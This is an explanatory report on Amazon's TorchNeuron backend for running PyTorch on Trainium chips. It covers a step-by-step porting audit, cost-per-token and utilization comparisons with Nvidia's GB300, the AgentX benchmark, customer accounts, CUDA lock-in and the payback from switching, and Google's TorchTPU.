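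Chen and Patel report that Amazon uses up to 80,000 physical cores for automated quality control. If these are the cores inside Trainium chips, with eight per chip, that is up to 10,000 chips. They say they had to fight engineers at other AI chip makers "tooth and nail" to get a reasonably stable set of test machines. With so many chips, Amazon can test on many at once and repeat a test often enough to catch faults that depend on timing. But a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs can still show up in a customer's million-step training job, and Amazon can't test private models it has never seen.

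### An audit before moving a program

The first three steps need no Trainium chip.

1. Search the code for `cuda`, `triton`, `float64`, `.double()` and `float8`, and for files ending in `.cu`, which contain CUDA code. Device names are easy to replace. Custom kernels are usually the biggest job, so list every package that has them and find a replacement for each. Check the versions of Python, PyTorch and NumPy at the same time.

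2. List the operators the program uses and look them up in AWS's compatibility table. This code records them during one training step on an ordinary computer:

```python
from torch.utils._python_dispatch import TorchDispatchMode

class ListOperators(TorchDispatchMode):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.names = set()
    def __torch_dispatch__(self, func, types, args=(), kwargs=None):
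        self.names.add(str(func))
        return func(*args, **(kwargs or {}))

with ListOperators() as log:
    loss_fn(model(x), t).backward()
    optimizer.step()
print(sorted(log.names))
```

A matrix multiplication appears as `aten.mm.default`. A few names, especially those for attention, depend on the device and may differ on Trainium. A small copy of the model is enough if it has the same kinds of layer.

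3. On the current hardware, save the weights, a few batches of input, and the resulting outputs, loss and gradients in float32. Then repeat the run in bfloat16, if the model will use it on Trainium. The difference between the two runs shows how much rounding error is normal for this model. Turn off random features such as dropout, because two kinds of chip may produce different random numbers from the same seed.

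4. Rent the smallest suitable Trainium server and run the same batches in eager mode. Read the warnings for CPU fallbacks and compare the results with the saved ones. Include the shortest and longest inputs, an incomplete batch and, if the program pads its data, an entirely empty text.

5. Compile the model with `fullgraph=True` and `dynamic=False`, and compare the results again. An error at this stage identifies either Python code that needs changing or an operation that TorchNeuron can't translate.

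6. If the final job will use several chips, repeat the comparison on at least two servers, since one server can't reveal a fault in the exchanges between them.

7. Train for a few hundred steps on both kinds of hardware, with the same data in the same order. The two loss curves should stay close together, though they won't match exactly. Time the later steps, after compilation has finished, and multiply by the price of the server to get the cost of a full run.

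The saved batches and results are still useful after the move, because changes like the one to integer conversion can alter a model's output when the team upgrades the Neuron SDK. The team can check for this by rerunning steps 4 and 5 on the new version, which takes much less time than the first audit did.

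## Measured speed, cost and independent trials

In the last step of the audit, a team learns how fast its own program runs on Trainium and what a full run would cost. Published figures are a weaker guide because most compare Amazon's new software with its old software, and some customers' reports contain little more than praise. The main exception is a public inference benchmark that Amazon entered in late November 2026. There appears to be no public test that trains the same model with TorchNeuron on Trainium and on Nvidia GPUs and reports the speed and cost of both.

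### Two measures for comparing chips

Such a test would need two measures. Both count tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

```
model FLOPs utilization = useful calculations per second / chip's peak
cost per million tokens = price per hour / tokens per hour × 1,000,000
```

Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the share of a chip's peak speed used for arithmetic the model needs. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Suppose a Trn2 server with 16 chips trains a model with 8 billion weights on 100,000 tokens a second. At six FLOPs per weight for each token, the model needs 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second. AWS rates a Trainium2 chip at 667 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so the server's peak is about 10.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second and the MFU is 45%. If the program uses activation checkpointing, the recomputed activations don't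 count as useful work, so the MFU can be low even when the chip is busy.

A low MFU usually means that the chip is waiting for data, Python or other chips, so MFU is useful for judging software. It isn't enough for choosing which chip to rent, because a chip that reaches 60% of a 2.5-petaflop peak does less work than one that reaches 40% of a 5-petaflop peak.

Buyers can make that choice by comparing cost per million tokens. In another invented example, a server that costs $40 an hour and produces 20,000 tokens a second produces 72 million tokens an hour, at about $0.56 per million. A server that costs $60 an hour and produces 36,000 tokens a second is the better buy, at about $0.46 per million.

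Costs are only comparable at the same speed per user, though. A server can process more tokens in total by handling more users at once, but each user then gets an answer more slowly, so a supplier could make its chip look cheaper by quoting the cost at a slower speed. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running one language model on Nvidia's GB300 at $0.06 per million tokens when each user gets 42 tokens a second, and $0.07 when each gets 55.

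### SemiAnalysis's trial of TorchNeuron

The most detailed outside opinion of TorchNeuron comes from Chen and Patel at SemiAnalysis, who published it on 23 October 2026, four days after Amazon's announcement. The firm's engineers had used racks of Trainium3 chips for "the past couple of weeks", so they must have started before the public beta. They ran TorchTitan on TorchNeuron and examined their programs with Neuron Explorer.

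They found the experience "great" and the direction right, but they ran into a couple of bugs and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They rated Neuron Explorer, which helps developers find out why a model is slow, well above Nvidia's and AMD's profilers. They expected further improvement, partly because Amazon's engineers were working quickly with the help of AI agents, and partly because AWS had hired the engineer who led Google's effort to run PyTorch natively on its TPU chips.

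Part of the article is paywalled, and its opening doesn't describe the bugs or give any measured training speed, MFU or cost. The verdict is still useful evidence of how TorchNeuron feels to people who know Nvidia's software well and had criticized Amazon's earlier attempts. But Amazon had already adapted TorchTitan for Trainium, so a research group with unusual code of its own could have a harder time and might have fewer specialists to deal with the problems.

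Chen and Patel disclose no payment from Amazon in that opening. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells research on AI chips, including a subscription forecast of the accelerator market. Amazon also had some part in the firm's November tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Amazon's engineers explained the chip's design and helped validate the experiments, which is help that outside testers often need with an unfamiliar chip.

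### Amazon's gains over its own earlier software

Amazon's headline performance figure is that GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, now serves up to 2.5 times more throughput. The baseline is Neuron 2.32, the release that AWS had published two months earlier. Throughput is the number of tokens that a server handles per second for all its users together. The two most recent releases compare as follows:

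| Model served with vLLM Neuron | August 2026, over the previous release | October 2026, over August |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | up to 50% more | up to 2.5 times |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | up to 25% more | up to 38% more |

(For August, AWS gave the first figure for GPT-OSS in general, without specifying the size of the model.)

If both maximum gains applied to the same workload, GPT-OSS-120B would now run 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times as fast as in July. This doesn't show how Trainium compares with Nvidia. If the July version handled 1,000 tokens a second, the October version would handle 3,750, but an Nvidia server at the same price might handle 2,000 or 10,000. The large gain may also reflect a poor starting point, since the July version was the plug-in's first beta.

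Nvidia's software is improving too. Hart (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token* that two of Nvidia's serving programs cut the cost of running the same GPT-OSS-120B on its Blackwell GPUs from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens within two months of launch, a 5.5-fold reduction from software alone. Any comparison between Amazon and Nvidia therefore needs to include the date and software version for both.

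It is also unclear how much of the October gain came from TorchNeuron. The plug-in began using TorchNeuron's compiler backend by default in that release, but Amazon also updated vLLM from version 0.24 to 0.29, improved the Neuron compiler and published handwritten kernels tuned for GPT-OSS. To separate these effects, a tester would have to run the new plug-in with both the old and new compilation routes.

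### Trainium3 and Nvidia's GB300 on paper

The GB300 NVL72 is an Nvidia system that joins 72 GPUs of the Blackwell Ultra generation. Amazon's nearest equivalent is the largest Trn3 UltraServer, with 144 chips:

| | One Trainium3 chip | One GB300 GPU | 144 Trainium3 chips | 72 GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 706 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
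| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 2.5 petaflops | about 5 petaflops | 362 petaflops | about 360 petaflops |
| Estimated cost of ownership per hour | $1.05 | $2.31 | $151 | $166 |

The totals for Trainium3 and its memory bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes per second come from AWS. Researchers used a slightly lower figure, 4.7, in the earlier attention example. Nvidia's arithmetic peak follows from Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*, which puts a Trainium3 chip at roughly half the speed of a Blackwell Ultra GPU. Hart gives 8 terabytes per second for the B200, the previous Blackwell GPU, and the GB300's memory has the same bandwidth.

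A Trainium3 chip is the smaller of the two, but the complete systems have almost the same memory and peak arithmetic speed. Amazon's system has 23% more memory bandwidth. It also has twice as many chips, so a program has to divide its work into more parts and the chips exchange more results.

The costs in the table are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company) pays to own and run each chip. They aren't the rental prices AWS sets for its customers, which also have to cover Amazon's profit. Ownership cost may become more relevant to outsiders in 2027, when Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 chips to other companies, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). Those buyers will pay Amazon's selling price, so their costs will be higher than Amazon's own.

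By these estimates, Trainium3 offers about 11% more peak arithmetic, 10% more memory and 35% more memory bandwidth per dollar than the GB300. If the software were equally good, one would expect an advantage of about 10% to 35% for most work, but the published benchmark shows a much bigger one.

### Trainium3 in the AgentX benchmark

AgentX is part of InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of inference tests. It measures how well a server handles coding agents, which are AI programs that read files, run commands and work through a task in many steps. In August, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced the test in *AgentX* and released it as open source.

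The benchmark replays recorded work, and Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, reports that the first recordings came from 393 sessions with Claude Code. The median request contained about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, because an agent sends its whole history again at each step. In about 44% of the sessions, the agent started other agents to help.

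Amazon submitted its Trainium3 results on 25 November. The test used GLM-5.2/5.3, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights, with vLLM and a 4-bit format. SemiAnalysis compared the chips by the total number of tokens they handled per dollar, at several speeds of service. The speed is roughly what the slowest tenth of users get. These are the results relative to the GB300, with a column that removes the effect of cost:

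| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per dollar, Trainium3 ÷ GB300 | Tokens per chip, Trainium3 ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| about 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| about 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The last column gives the relative speed per chip, which is each result divided by 2.2, because an hour on a GB300 costs $2.31 ÷ $1.05 = 2.2 times as much as an hour on a Trainium3 chip. At best, Trainium3 was about 4% faster, which is probably the 4% in the headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). The two chips did about the same amount of work, and Trainium3 won because, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, it costs less than half as much to own.

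A customer can use the last column with real prices. If AWS charged the same for a Trainium3 chip as for a GB300, the GB300 would be cheaper per token at three of the four speeds. Trainium3 is cheaper at all four only if it rents for less than about 90% of the GB300's price. At a 30% discount, Trainium3 would produce 29% more tokens per dollar than the GB300 at the slowest speed (0.90 ÷ 0.70) and 48% more at the speed where it compares best.

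Trainium3 did surprisingly well to match the GB300's work per chip, since each chip has half the peak 8-bit arithmetic and about 60% of the bandwidth. It must have used its hardware considerably more fully. SemiAnalysis partly credits wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over many chips. Each chip applies its few experts to tokens from many users at a time, so it reads fewer weights from memory per token.

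Chen and colleagues also tested parts of the chip separately and found that Trainium3 can reach its full memory bandwidth with small transfers, which they say is impossible on Nvidia's GPUs. This would help with an agent's requests if the server has to fetch its data in many small pieces. Better tuning of Amazon's entry could also explain some of the difference.

Nvidia's system started answering much sooner. At peak performance, nine out of ten requests got their first token within 1.8 seconds on the GB300 and within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3, according to EconoTimes. An agent may make hundreds of requests in one task. An extra 2.7 seconds on each of 200 consecutive requests would add nine minutes, although most requests would have a smaller delay. Chen and colleagues agree that time to first token needs work, but they rate Trainium3 as "very competitive" on total time per request.

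The price per token also depends heavily on the workload. More than 99% of the tokens in the median AgentX request are input. According to Quilici and colleagues, the server can reuse over 95% of input tokens from its key-value cache, so in a request with 142,000 input tokens, the chip may have to process only about 7,000 from scratch. A service that writes long answers to short questions would get far fewer total tokens per dollar, and Trainium3's lead could be larger or smaller.

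SemiAnalysis labelled Amazon's results an "official preview" and said they might change as validation continued. Chen and colleagues rank Trainium3 above every other accelerator in the test except Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system and the successor to Blackwell. Faisal reports that, by Nvidia's own figures on the same dashboard, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Both results show what a chip can do when its maker tunes it, as Amazon and Nvidia each did for their own entries.

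That also limits what AgentX can show about TorchNeuron. The benchmark probably used TorchNeuron's compiler backend, the default in vLLM Neuron. But AWS hadn't listed GLM among the plug-in's models in its announcements up to October, so Amazon's engineers probably prepared GLM specially. The benchmark is good evidence that Trainium3 can serve a large model cheaply after such preparation, but an unmodified PyTorch program could run far more slowly.

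### What early customers report

Radar Digital's *Amazon TorchNeuron enables running PyTorch on Trainium chips* (2026) reports more than 30 early customers. Schultz lists their fields as robotics, video, world models, self-driving cars, speech, drug discovery, language models and finance. A world model predicts how a scene will change, for example when a robot moves. The range of fields suggests that TorchNeuron can run several kinds of model, but a company "building on" the software may still be experimenting with it.

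The named users include Cartesia and the Lieber Institute for Brain Development, a medical research institute. Both are developing with TorchNeuron, according to 최 (2026) in *AWS, 파이토치 AI 코드 그대로 돌린다⋯'토치뉴런' 공개*. Cartesia's remark about "minimal changes" would be more informative if it included the number of lines changed or days spent.

The speech-recognition company Deepgram and AWS reported gains on particular workloads after months of tuning on Trainium2, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026). This is some of the most useful information from any customer because it covers the work of making a program fast, which can still take months even when TorchNeuron gets the program running with a line of code.

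Pulse 2.0's *Amazon Trainium Gains Traction Among World Model AI Startups* relays Amazon's account that Odyssey, a start-up that builds world models, got a "much higher share of useful compute" from Trainium, and that this could improve the economics of such companies. A higher share means less of the chip's capacity was wasted. Whether it made Odyssey's work cheaper depends on each chip's peak speed and price.

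Other statements, including the Meta director's welcome in Simpson's post, are endorsements without measurements. On AWS's customer page, Hugging Face calls itself "incredibly excited about Trainium3", and another partner praises the chips as powerful and easy to use. Hugging Face and Meta know PyTorch's users well, so their support does suggest that Amazon chose a sensible way to connect its chip to PyTorch.

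Anthropic's use of Trainium is the best evidence that the chips work at large scale. Chen and Patel report that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its models to the public and to generate the trial answers that models learn from in reinforcement learning. But Anthropic writes its own low-level code for the chips, so its success doesn't show what a team would get from TorchNeuron alone.

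### How long a move takes to pay for itself

For a company deciding whether to switch, the time its engineers spend can matter as much as the cost per token. Suppose a company spends $500,000 a year on GPUs, and Trainium would do the same work for 25% less. It would save $125,000 a year. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month, the payback time depends on the effort like this (all these figures are invented):

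| Work needed | Cost of the move | Time to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers for three weeks | about $30,000 | 3 months |
| Two engineers for three months | $120,000 | 11.5 months |
| Two engineers for nine months | $360,000 | nearly 3 years |

The first row might describe a standard model that needs only the audit and a few edits, and the last row a model with several custom kernels to replace. If the saving were 5% instead of 25%, even the three-week move would take more than a year to pay for itself. At a 25% saving, a company that spends $50 million a year would recover the cost of the nine-month move in under two weeks.

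TorchNeuron therefore helps companies with modest chip budgets and fairly standard code the most, since they could easily lose money on a full rewrite. The timing run at the end of the audit would measure their own model's MFU and cost per token before they commit to moving.

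## What ties developers to CUDA, and which ties TorchNeuron loosens

A company that needs nine months to leave Nvidia spends most of that time replacing what it built around CUDA. Economists call the cost of leaving a supplier lock-in. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026), an analysis for companies' technology chiefs, points out that a model made of standard PyTorch layers "was never inherently a CUDA-only intellectual asset". The expensive part is usually the kernels, serving software, tests and habits built up around the model. TorchNeuron makes some of these much easier to replace but hardly helps with others.

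### From program code to the supply of chips

TorchNeuron helps most with a program's own code. According to Reuters, Nvidia has spent more than a decade on CUDA, which makes PyTorch code run well on its GPUs. In that time, developers have written `"cuda"` into many scripts, which they can now move to Trainium by replacing the device names. Colin Brace, a vice president at Amazon's chip unit, told Reuters the work was about "meeting customers where they're at". But replacing the names doesn't remove any dependence on Nvidia in the packages a script imports.

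Most PyTorch programs also depend indirectly on Nvidia's math libraries. On a GPU, PyTorch typically calls cuBLAS to multiply matrices and cuDNN for convolutions. Because PyTorch makes these calls, TorchNeuron can substitute its own compiled operators, though it doesn't yet have a native version of every operator. Frontier reports that AWS ran PyTorch's test suite in August and recorded about 154,000 outcomes, of which 69,000 were skipped tests. PyTorch's normal rules account for about 30,000 of the skips. AWS deliberately excluded the other 39,000, about 22,000 of them because TorchNeuron had no native version of the operator.

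Not counting tests that PyTorch itself skips, AWS excluded 39,000 of 124,000 tests, or 31%. The share of programs that fail is probably much lower, since the suite covers rare operators and number formats as well as common ones. But some users will run into the gaps quickly, because the beta excludes or restricts sparse tensors, which save memory by storing only the non-zero entries, and forward-mode differentiation, a way of computing gradients that some scientific programs use. TorchNeuron also doesn't help with C++ programs that call cuBLAS directly, without PyTorch.

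TorchNeuron replaces Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, for code that uses `torch.distributed`, but developers have to rewrite code that calls NCCL directly. Trainium also limits how many communication groups one compiled NEFF file can use. The maximum was 12 until August, when AWS raised it to 16. A job that combines tensor, pipeline, expert and data parallelism needs several groups at once, so a complicated job might reach the limit.

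Custom kernels still tie developers strongly to CUDA, because TorchNeuron doesn't translate CUDA kernels into NKI. Cartesia, which made "minimal changes" to its PyTorch code, is still writing NKI kernels for the layers where speed matters most, according to Frontier.

Debugging and monitoring tools tie developers to Nvidia less than they used to. PyTorch's profiler works on Trainium, and SemiAnalysis preferred Amazon's viewer to Nvidia's. In October AWS released a public beta of Neuron Observer, which monitors cluster health. AWS says the tool detects a problem in under a second and identifies the server or chip responsible. It can send its readings to Prometheus, a monitoring system that many companies already use.

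Operations teams still have to replace scripts that use `nvidia-smi`, Nvidia's command for checking a GPU, and they may soon have to rewrite the replacements. In October AWS moved most of the files the Trainium driver uses to report a chip's status. AWS will also change the output of `neuron-ls`, the command that lists a server's chips, in Neuron 2.34.

Experience is harder to move to Trainium than code. An engineer who knows PyTorch can start using Trainium at once, but one who has spent years tuning CUDA kernels has learned to arrange threads, which NKI doesn't have. Teams also learn how their own GPUs behave, such as which batch size runs out of memory and which warnings they can ignore, and must relearn this on Trainium. Developers can often find an answer to a puzzling CUDA error that someone posted years ago, but TorchNeuron has been public for less than two months.

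New research tends to run on Nvidia's GPUs first because most researchers use them. If they publish a plain PyTorch version, a Trainium user may now be able to try it the same day. But the fast version is often a CUDA or Triton kernel, and Trainium users then need an NKI equivalent. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi Delta Attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, with GPU kernels in October 2025, and AWS added an experimental NKI kernel for it a year later. AI agents that write kernels could shorten such delays.

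TorchNeuron can't change the supply of chips. A student can write a program on a gaming PC with an Nvidia card, rent bigger GPUs from almost any cloud company and later buy some for a private data centre, using CUDA throughout. By mid-November, Nvidia's newest system was shipping to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's filing.

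Trainium customers have only one supplier. Amazon offers to install the chips in a customer's own data centre, as AI Factories, but AWS still manages the equipment. Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 chips to other companies in 2027, which would give some large buyers more independence.

### When a switch pays

Suppose, using invented figures, that a team spends $240,000 a month on GPUs and expects Trainium to do the same work for a quarter less, saving $60,000 a month. (Deepgram's reported gain of 60% more audio per dollar would be a saving of 37.5%.) If porting the program costs $150,000, the port pays for itself in 2.5 months. If the program is standard PyTorch and the port costs only $12,500, it pays for itself in about six days.

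Many teams would want to keep the GPU version working as well, so that they could go back or use both kinds of chip. They then have to test every change twice and investigate any differences. This cost reduces the saving every month:

```
payback time = cost of the port / (monthly saving − monthly cost of two versions)
```

The table compares this team with a smaller one that spends $40,000 a month and also expects to save a quarter:

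| Monthly saving | Monthly cost of two versions | Payback if the port costs $150,000 | Payback if it costs $12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | none | 2.5 months | 6 days |
| $60,000 | $10,000 | 3 months | 8 days |
| $10,000 | none | 15 months | 5 weeks |
| $10,000 | $4,000 | 25 months | 9 weeks |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | never | never |

The large team has good reason to move at either price. For the small team, a cheap port can make the difference between moving and staying, because 15 months may be longer than it expects to use the model. But if maintaining two versions costs it $10,000 a month, it gains nothing even from a free port. TorchNeuron can help with this too, since one script for both chips takes much less maintenance than two separate programs.

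The saving is also uncertain until the program runs at full speed. Suppose a team plans one year ahead and learns right after the port whether Trainium is cheaper. If it isn't, the team goes back to its GPUs and loses only the cost of the port. Leaving out the cost of two versions, the attempt is worthwhile on average if:

```
chance of success × saving over the year > cost of the port
```

The large team would save $720,000 over the year, so the $150,000 port needs a 21% chance of success to be worth trying, and the $12,500 port needs less than 2%. The small team would save $120,000, so the $150,000 port would lose money even if it were certain to succeed, while the $12,500 port needs a chance of just over 10%. A cheaper port therefore lets a team try Trainium even when it doubts that the move will work.

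This reasoning fails if the team signs a long contract before testing. If the large team commits to a year of Trainium and its program turns out to cost 10% more there, it loses $24,000 a month, or $288,000 over the year, which is nearly twice the cost of the expensive port.

A team that can port its code to Trainium cheaply can also benefit without switching, because its GPU supplier may lower prices to keep its business. A 15% discount would save the large team $36,000 a month, though Amazon would gain no customer.

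### Whether software was holding Trainium back

Two of Trainium's biggest customers made their commitments months before TorchNeuron's public release. Amazon announced on 27 February 2026 that OpenAI would use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and on 20 April that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts, according to slides by AWS (2026). Anthropic's figure covers future generations of the chip as well as current ones. Data-centre companies measure capacity by the electricity it needs. Assuming each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the maximum total of 7 gigawatts would power about 4.7 million chips.

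These deals are evidence against the view that poor software was keeping customers away from Trainium. Customer commitments were also growing before the release. Amazon reported that revenue commitments for Trainium had grown more than twentyfold in a year by the third quarter, which ended in September (陆, 2026, *亚马逊CEO谈英伟达风波*).

But neither customer is typical. Anthropic writes its own low-level code for Trainium, and OpenAI has the engineers to do the same. Amazon has also invested in both companies, so their contracts don't purely reflect the chip's merits. The April announcement, for example, covered both the Trainium capacity and a further $5 billion investment in Anthropic.

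Smaller developers are a better test, but there is little evidence about them so far. According to Newsquawk's summary of a report by the technology publication The Information, half a dozen people who use or work with the chips said recent software improvements were prompting smaller developers to consider moving more of their work to Trainium. The headline of what is probably the same report, *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers*, makes a stronger claim. Developers who are considering a move may still find that kernels they need are missing or that they would save too little.

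Software therefore seems to have limited how many customers Trainium had more than it limited how many chips Amazon could rent out. A few giant laboratories can use enough chips to fill data centres without TorchNeuron. Thousands of smaller companies can't spare engineers to learn a new chip, so a trial that takes little engineering work could decide whether they use Trainium. These companies may also have to compete with the two laboratories for chips, depending on how fast Amazon can build more.

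Amazon doesn't expect all its customers to leave Nvidia. 陆 reports that in August, AWS and Nvidia announced plans to put another 2 million Nvidia GPUs in AWS's data centres in 2027 and 2028. 郭涛 (Guo Tao), an investor and AI specialist whom 陆 interviewed, expects the big cloud companies to keep buying general-purpose GPUs for the most advanced training and to move high-volume inference gradually to their own chips. If he is right, TorchNeuron will matter most to companies that serve models to many users. These companies would gain less from its eager mode, which mainly helps researchers.

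### Exchanging Nvidia for Amazon

Critics can object that moving to Trainium only exchanges one dependence for another. A customer who dislikes one cloud company's GPU prices can rent the same model from a competitor, while a Trainium customer who leaves Amazon over price has to change chips as well as suppliers.

Amazon presents the close connection to its cloud as an advantage. According to Сизов (2026), in *Amazon робить потужний крок проти Nvidia за допомогою нового інструменту розробки TorchNeuron*, Brace argued that start-ups are better off on AWS than with a supplier that offers only computing power, because AWS already has the other services they will need. Brace was comparing AWS with newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, many of which have ties to Nvidia.

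Each extra service makes it harder to leave AWS, though, and moving data out also costs money. Transferring 500 terabytes out of Amazon's storage at $50 per terabyte (invented figures again) would cost $25,000, twice as much as the cheap port. A company that already keeps its data at AWS and rents Nvidia GPUs there could try Trainium without this cost and with little extra dependence on AWS.

The main reply to the objection is that standard PyTorch code can move back to GPUs. A developer changes `"neuron"` to `"cuda"`, removes the Neuron compiler setting if there is one, and retests the program. The trained weights are ordinary numbers that a GPU can load.

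This reply becomes weaker as a team tunes its program, because NKI kernels and compiled NEFF files run only on Amazon's chips. Suppose a team moves to Trainium for $12,500 and then spends $200,000 on NKI kernels. It can still leave, but it must either give up the speed those kernels added or pay for new GPU kernels. CUDA's lock-in grew in much the same way, as developers wrote faster code for one company's hardware.

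Kernels from Amazon's NKI Library tie a team to Trainium less than kernels the team writes itself. AWS supplied a plain PyTorch version with each new kernel in the October release, and in August it added them for 22 older kernels. A team that leaves Trainium can run the plain version on a GPU straight away and look for a faster one later. Teams that write their own NKI kernels could also write PyTorch versions, and run them regularly on a GPU to make sure they still work.

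Open-source code also protects customers, but only for the parts that Amazon has opened:

| Part | Status | What a customer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| TorchNeuron | Open source, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Add operators, fix bugs or maintain a copy |
| NKI Library and TorchTitan Neuron | Open source | Change the kernels or the training code |
| Neuron Agentic Development | Open source | Adapt the AI agents that write kernels |
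| NKI compiler | AWS called it open source in December 2025, when it was in private beta | Study how kernels become chip instructions, once AWS publishes the code |
| Graph compiler and runtime | Belong to AWS | Use them with TorchNeuron; the licence determines the rest |
| Trainium chips | Amazon's own design | Rent them from AWS |

Frontier makes the same distinction between the open backend and the compiler, runtime, chips and data-centre capacity that AWS owns. If a model fails because TorchNeuron translates an operator wrongly, a customer can fix the translation, but may have to wait for Amazon to fix a fault in the compiler. A company that needs to change the compiler, runtime or driver should read that package's licence first.

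Even if Amazon opened all its software, customers would still depend on it for chips. They could maintain the backend themselves if Amazon abandoned it, but they couldn't stop Amazon from raising its rental prices or giving scarce chips to bigger customers. Their best protection is a program that runs acceptably on another company's hardware.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia is too large for TorchNeuron to be an immediate threat. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this, and net income was $65.3 billion. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). These results can't show any effect of TorchNeuron, because the quarter ended six days after Amazon's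 announcement.

The giant cloud companies, several of which design their own AI chips, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. These figures imply that sales to the giant cloud companies grew by about 71%, so Nvidia's sales are growing fastest among customers that mostly can't design a chip or program an unfamiliar one by hand. Nvidia could lose some of these customers if TorchNeuron makes Trainium a realistic option for them.

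Nvidia could also afford to compete on price. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so its products cost it about $25 for every $100 of sales. If it cut all its prices by a fifth and its costs stayed the same, its gross margin would still be about 68%. If cloud companies passed that cut on to their customers, it would remove much of the saving that draws companies to Trainium. But Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while demand is this strong. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which suggests that it expects to sell far more.

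The Reuters story on the launch includes no comment from Nvidia. Amazon plays down the rivalry. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that he couldn't foresee a day when the two companies weren't partners, according to 陆.

Nvidia made its biggest recent move in AI software more than six weeks before TorchNeuron's public release. On 3 September, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face's site to share models and data, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, Diffusers and the other libraries that currently offer one of the easiest ways to use Trainium.

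Huang promised that Hugging Face would continue to support "multi-cloud and multi-accelerator development", and that its users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could keep this promise and still gain an advantage, for example if new models in Transformers worked on its GPUs from the first day and on Trainium some weeks later. Huang has since stepped down, so others will decide how to carry out the promise. If support for Trainium fell behind, Amazon could maintain its own copy of Transformers, which is open source, as it already does with TorchTitan.

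## How other chipmakers connect PyTorch to their hardware

Google released its own PyTorch backend, which works much like Amazon's, on 20 October 2026, the day TorchNeuron's public beta opened. AMD, Intel and Huawei had chosen different methods years earlier that let a program keep using Nvidia's device name. Those methods require fewer edits to the program than TorchNeuron does, but only AMD's also helps with CUDA kernels.

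### Google's TorchTPU

TorchTPU is a PyTorch backend for TPUs, Google's AI chips. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) says Google began work on it with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025. Google had already tried PyTorch/XLA, and then TorchAX, which translates PyTorch operations into JAX. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) blames these translation layers for many problems in vLLM. TorchTPU instead connects through PrivateUse1, as TorchNeuron does, and PyTorch's developers plan to retire PyTorch/XLA in favour of TorchTPU.

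One engineer, Robert Hundt, worked on both projects. He signed Google's post on TorchTPU in April and Amazon's launch post for TorchNeuron in October, so he is probably the engineer who SemiAnalysis said AWS had hired from Google.

In the April post, Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *TorchTPU*, describe three eager modes:

- Debug Eager runs one operation and waits for it to finish before issuing the next. It is slow, but an error appears at the operation that caused it.
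- Strict Eager also issues one operation at a time, but Python runs ahead while the chip works. This is how PyTorch normally behaves on a GPU.
- Fused Eager, also called DeferAndFuse, holds operations back and combines them into larger programs before sending them to the chip.

Google reported that Fused Eager was consistently 50% to more than 100% faster than Strict Eager. Conference slides from the same spring, van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), *TorchTPU*, give the time per step for small language models:

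| Workload | Debug | Strict | Fused | `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, training | 2.9 s | 0.64 s | 0.29 s | 0.047 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, forward pass | 0.31 s | 0.19 s | 0.10 s | 0.067 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training | 3.4 s | 2.0 s | 1.4 s | 0.85 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training on 8 TPUs with FSDP | 48 s | 40 s | 25 s | 25 s |

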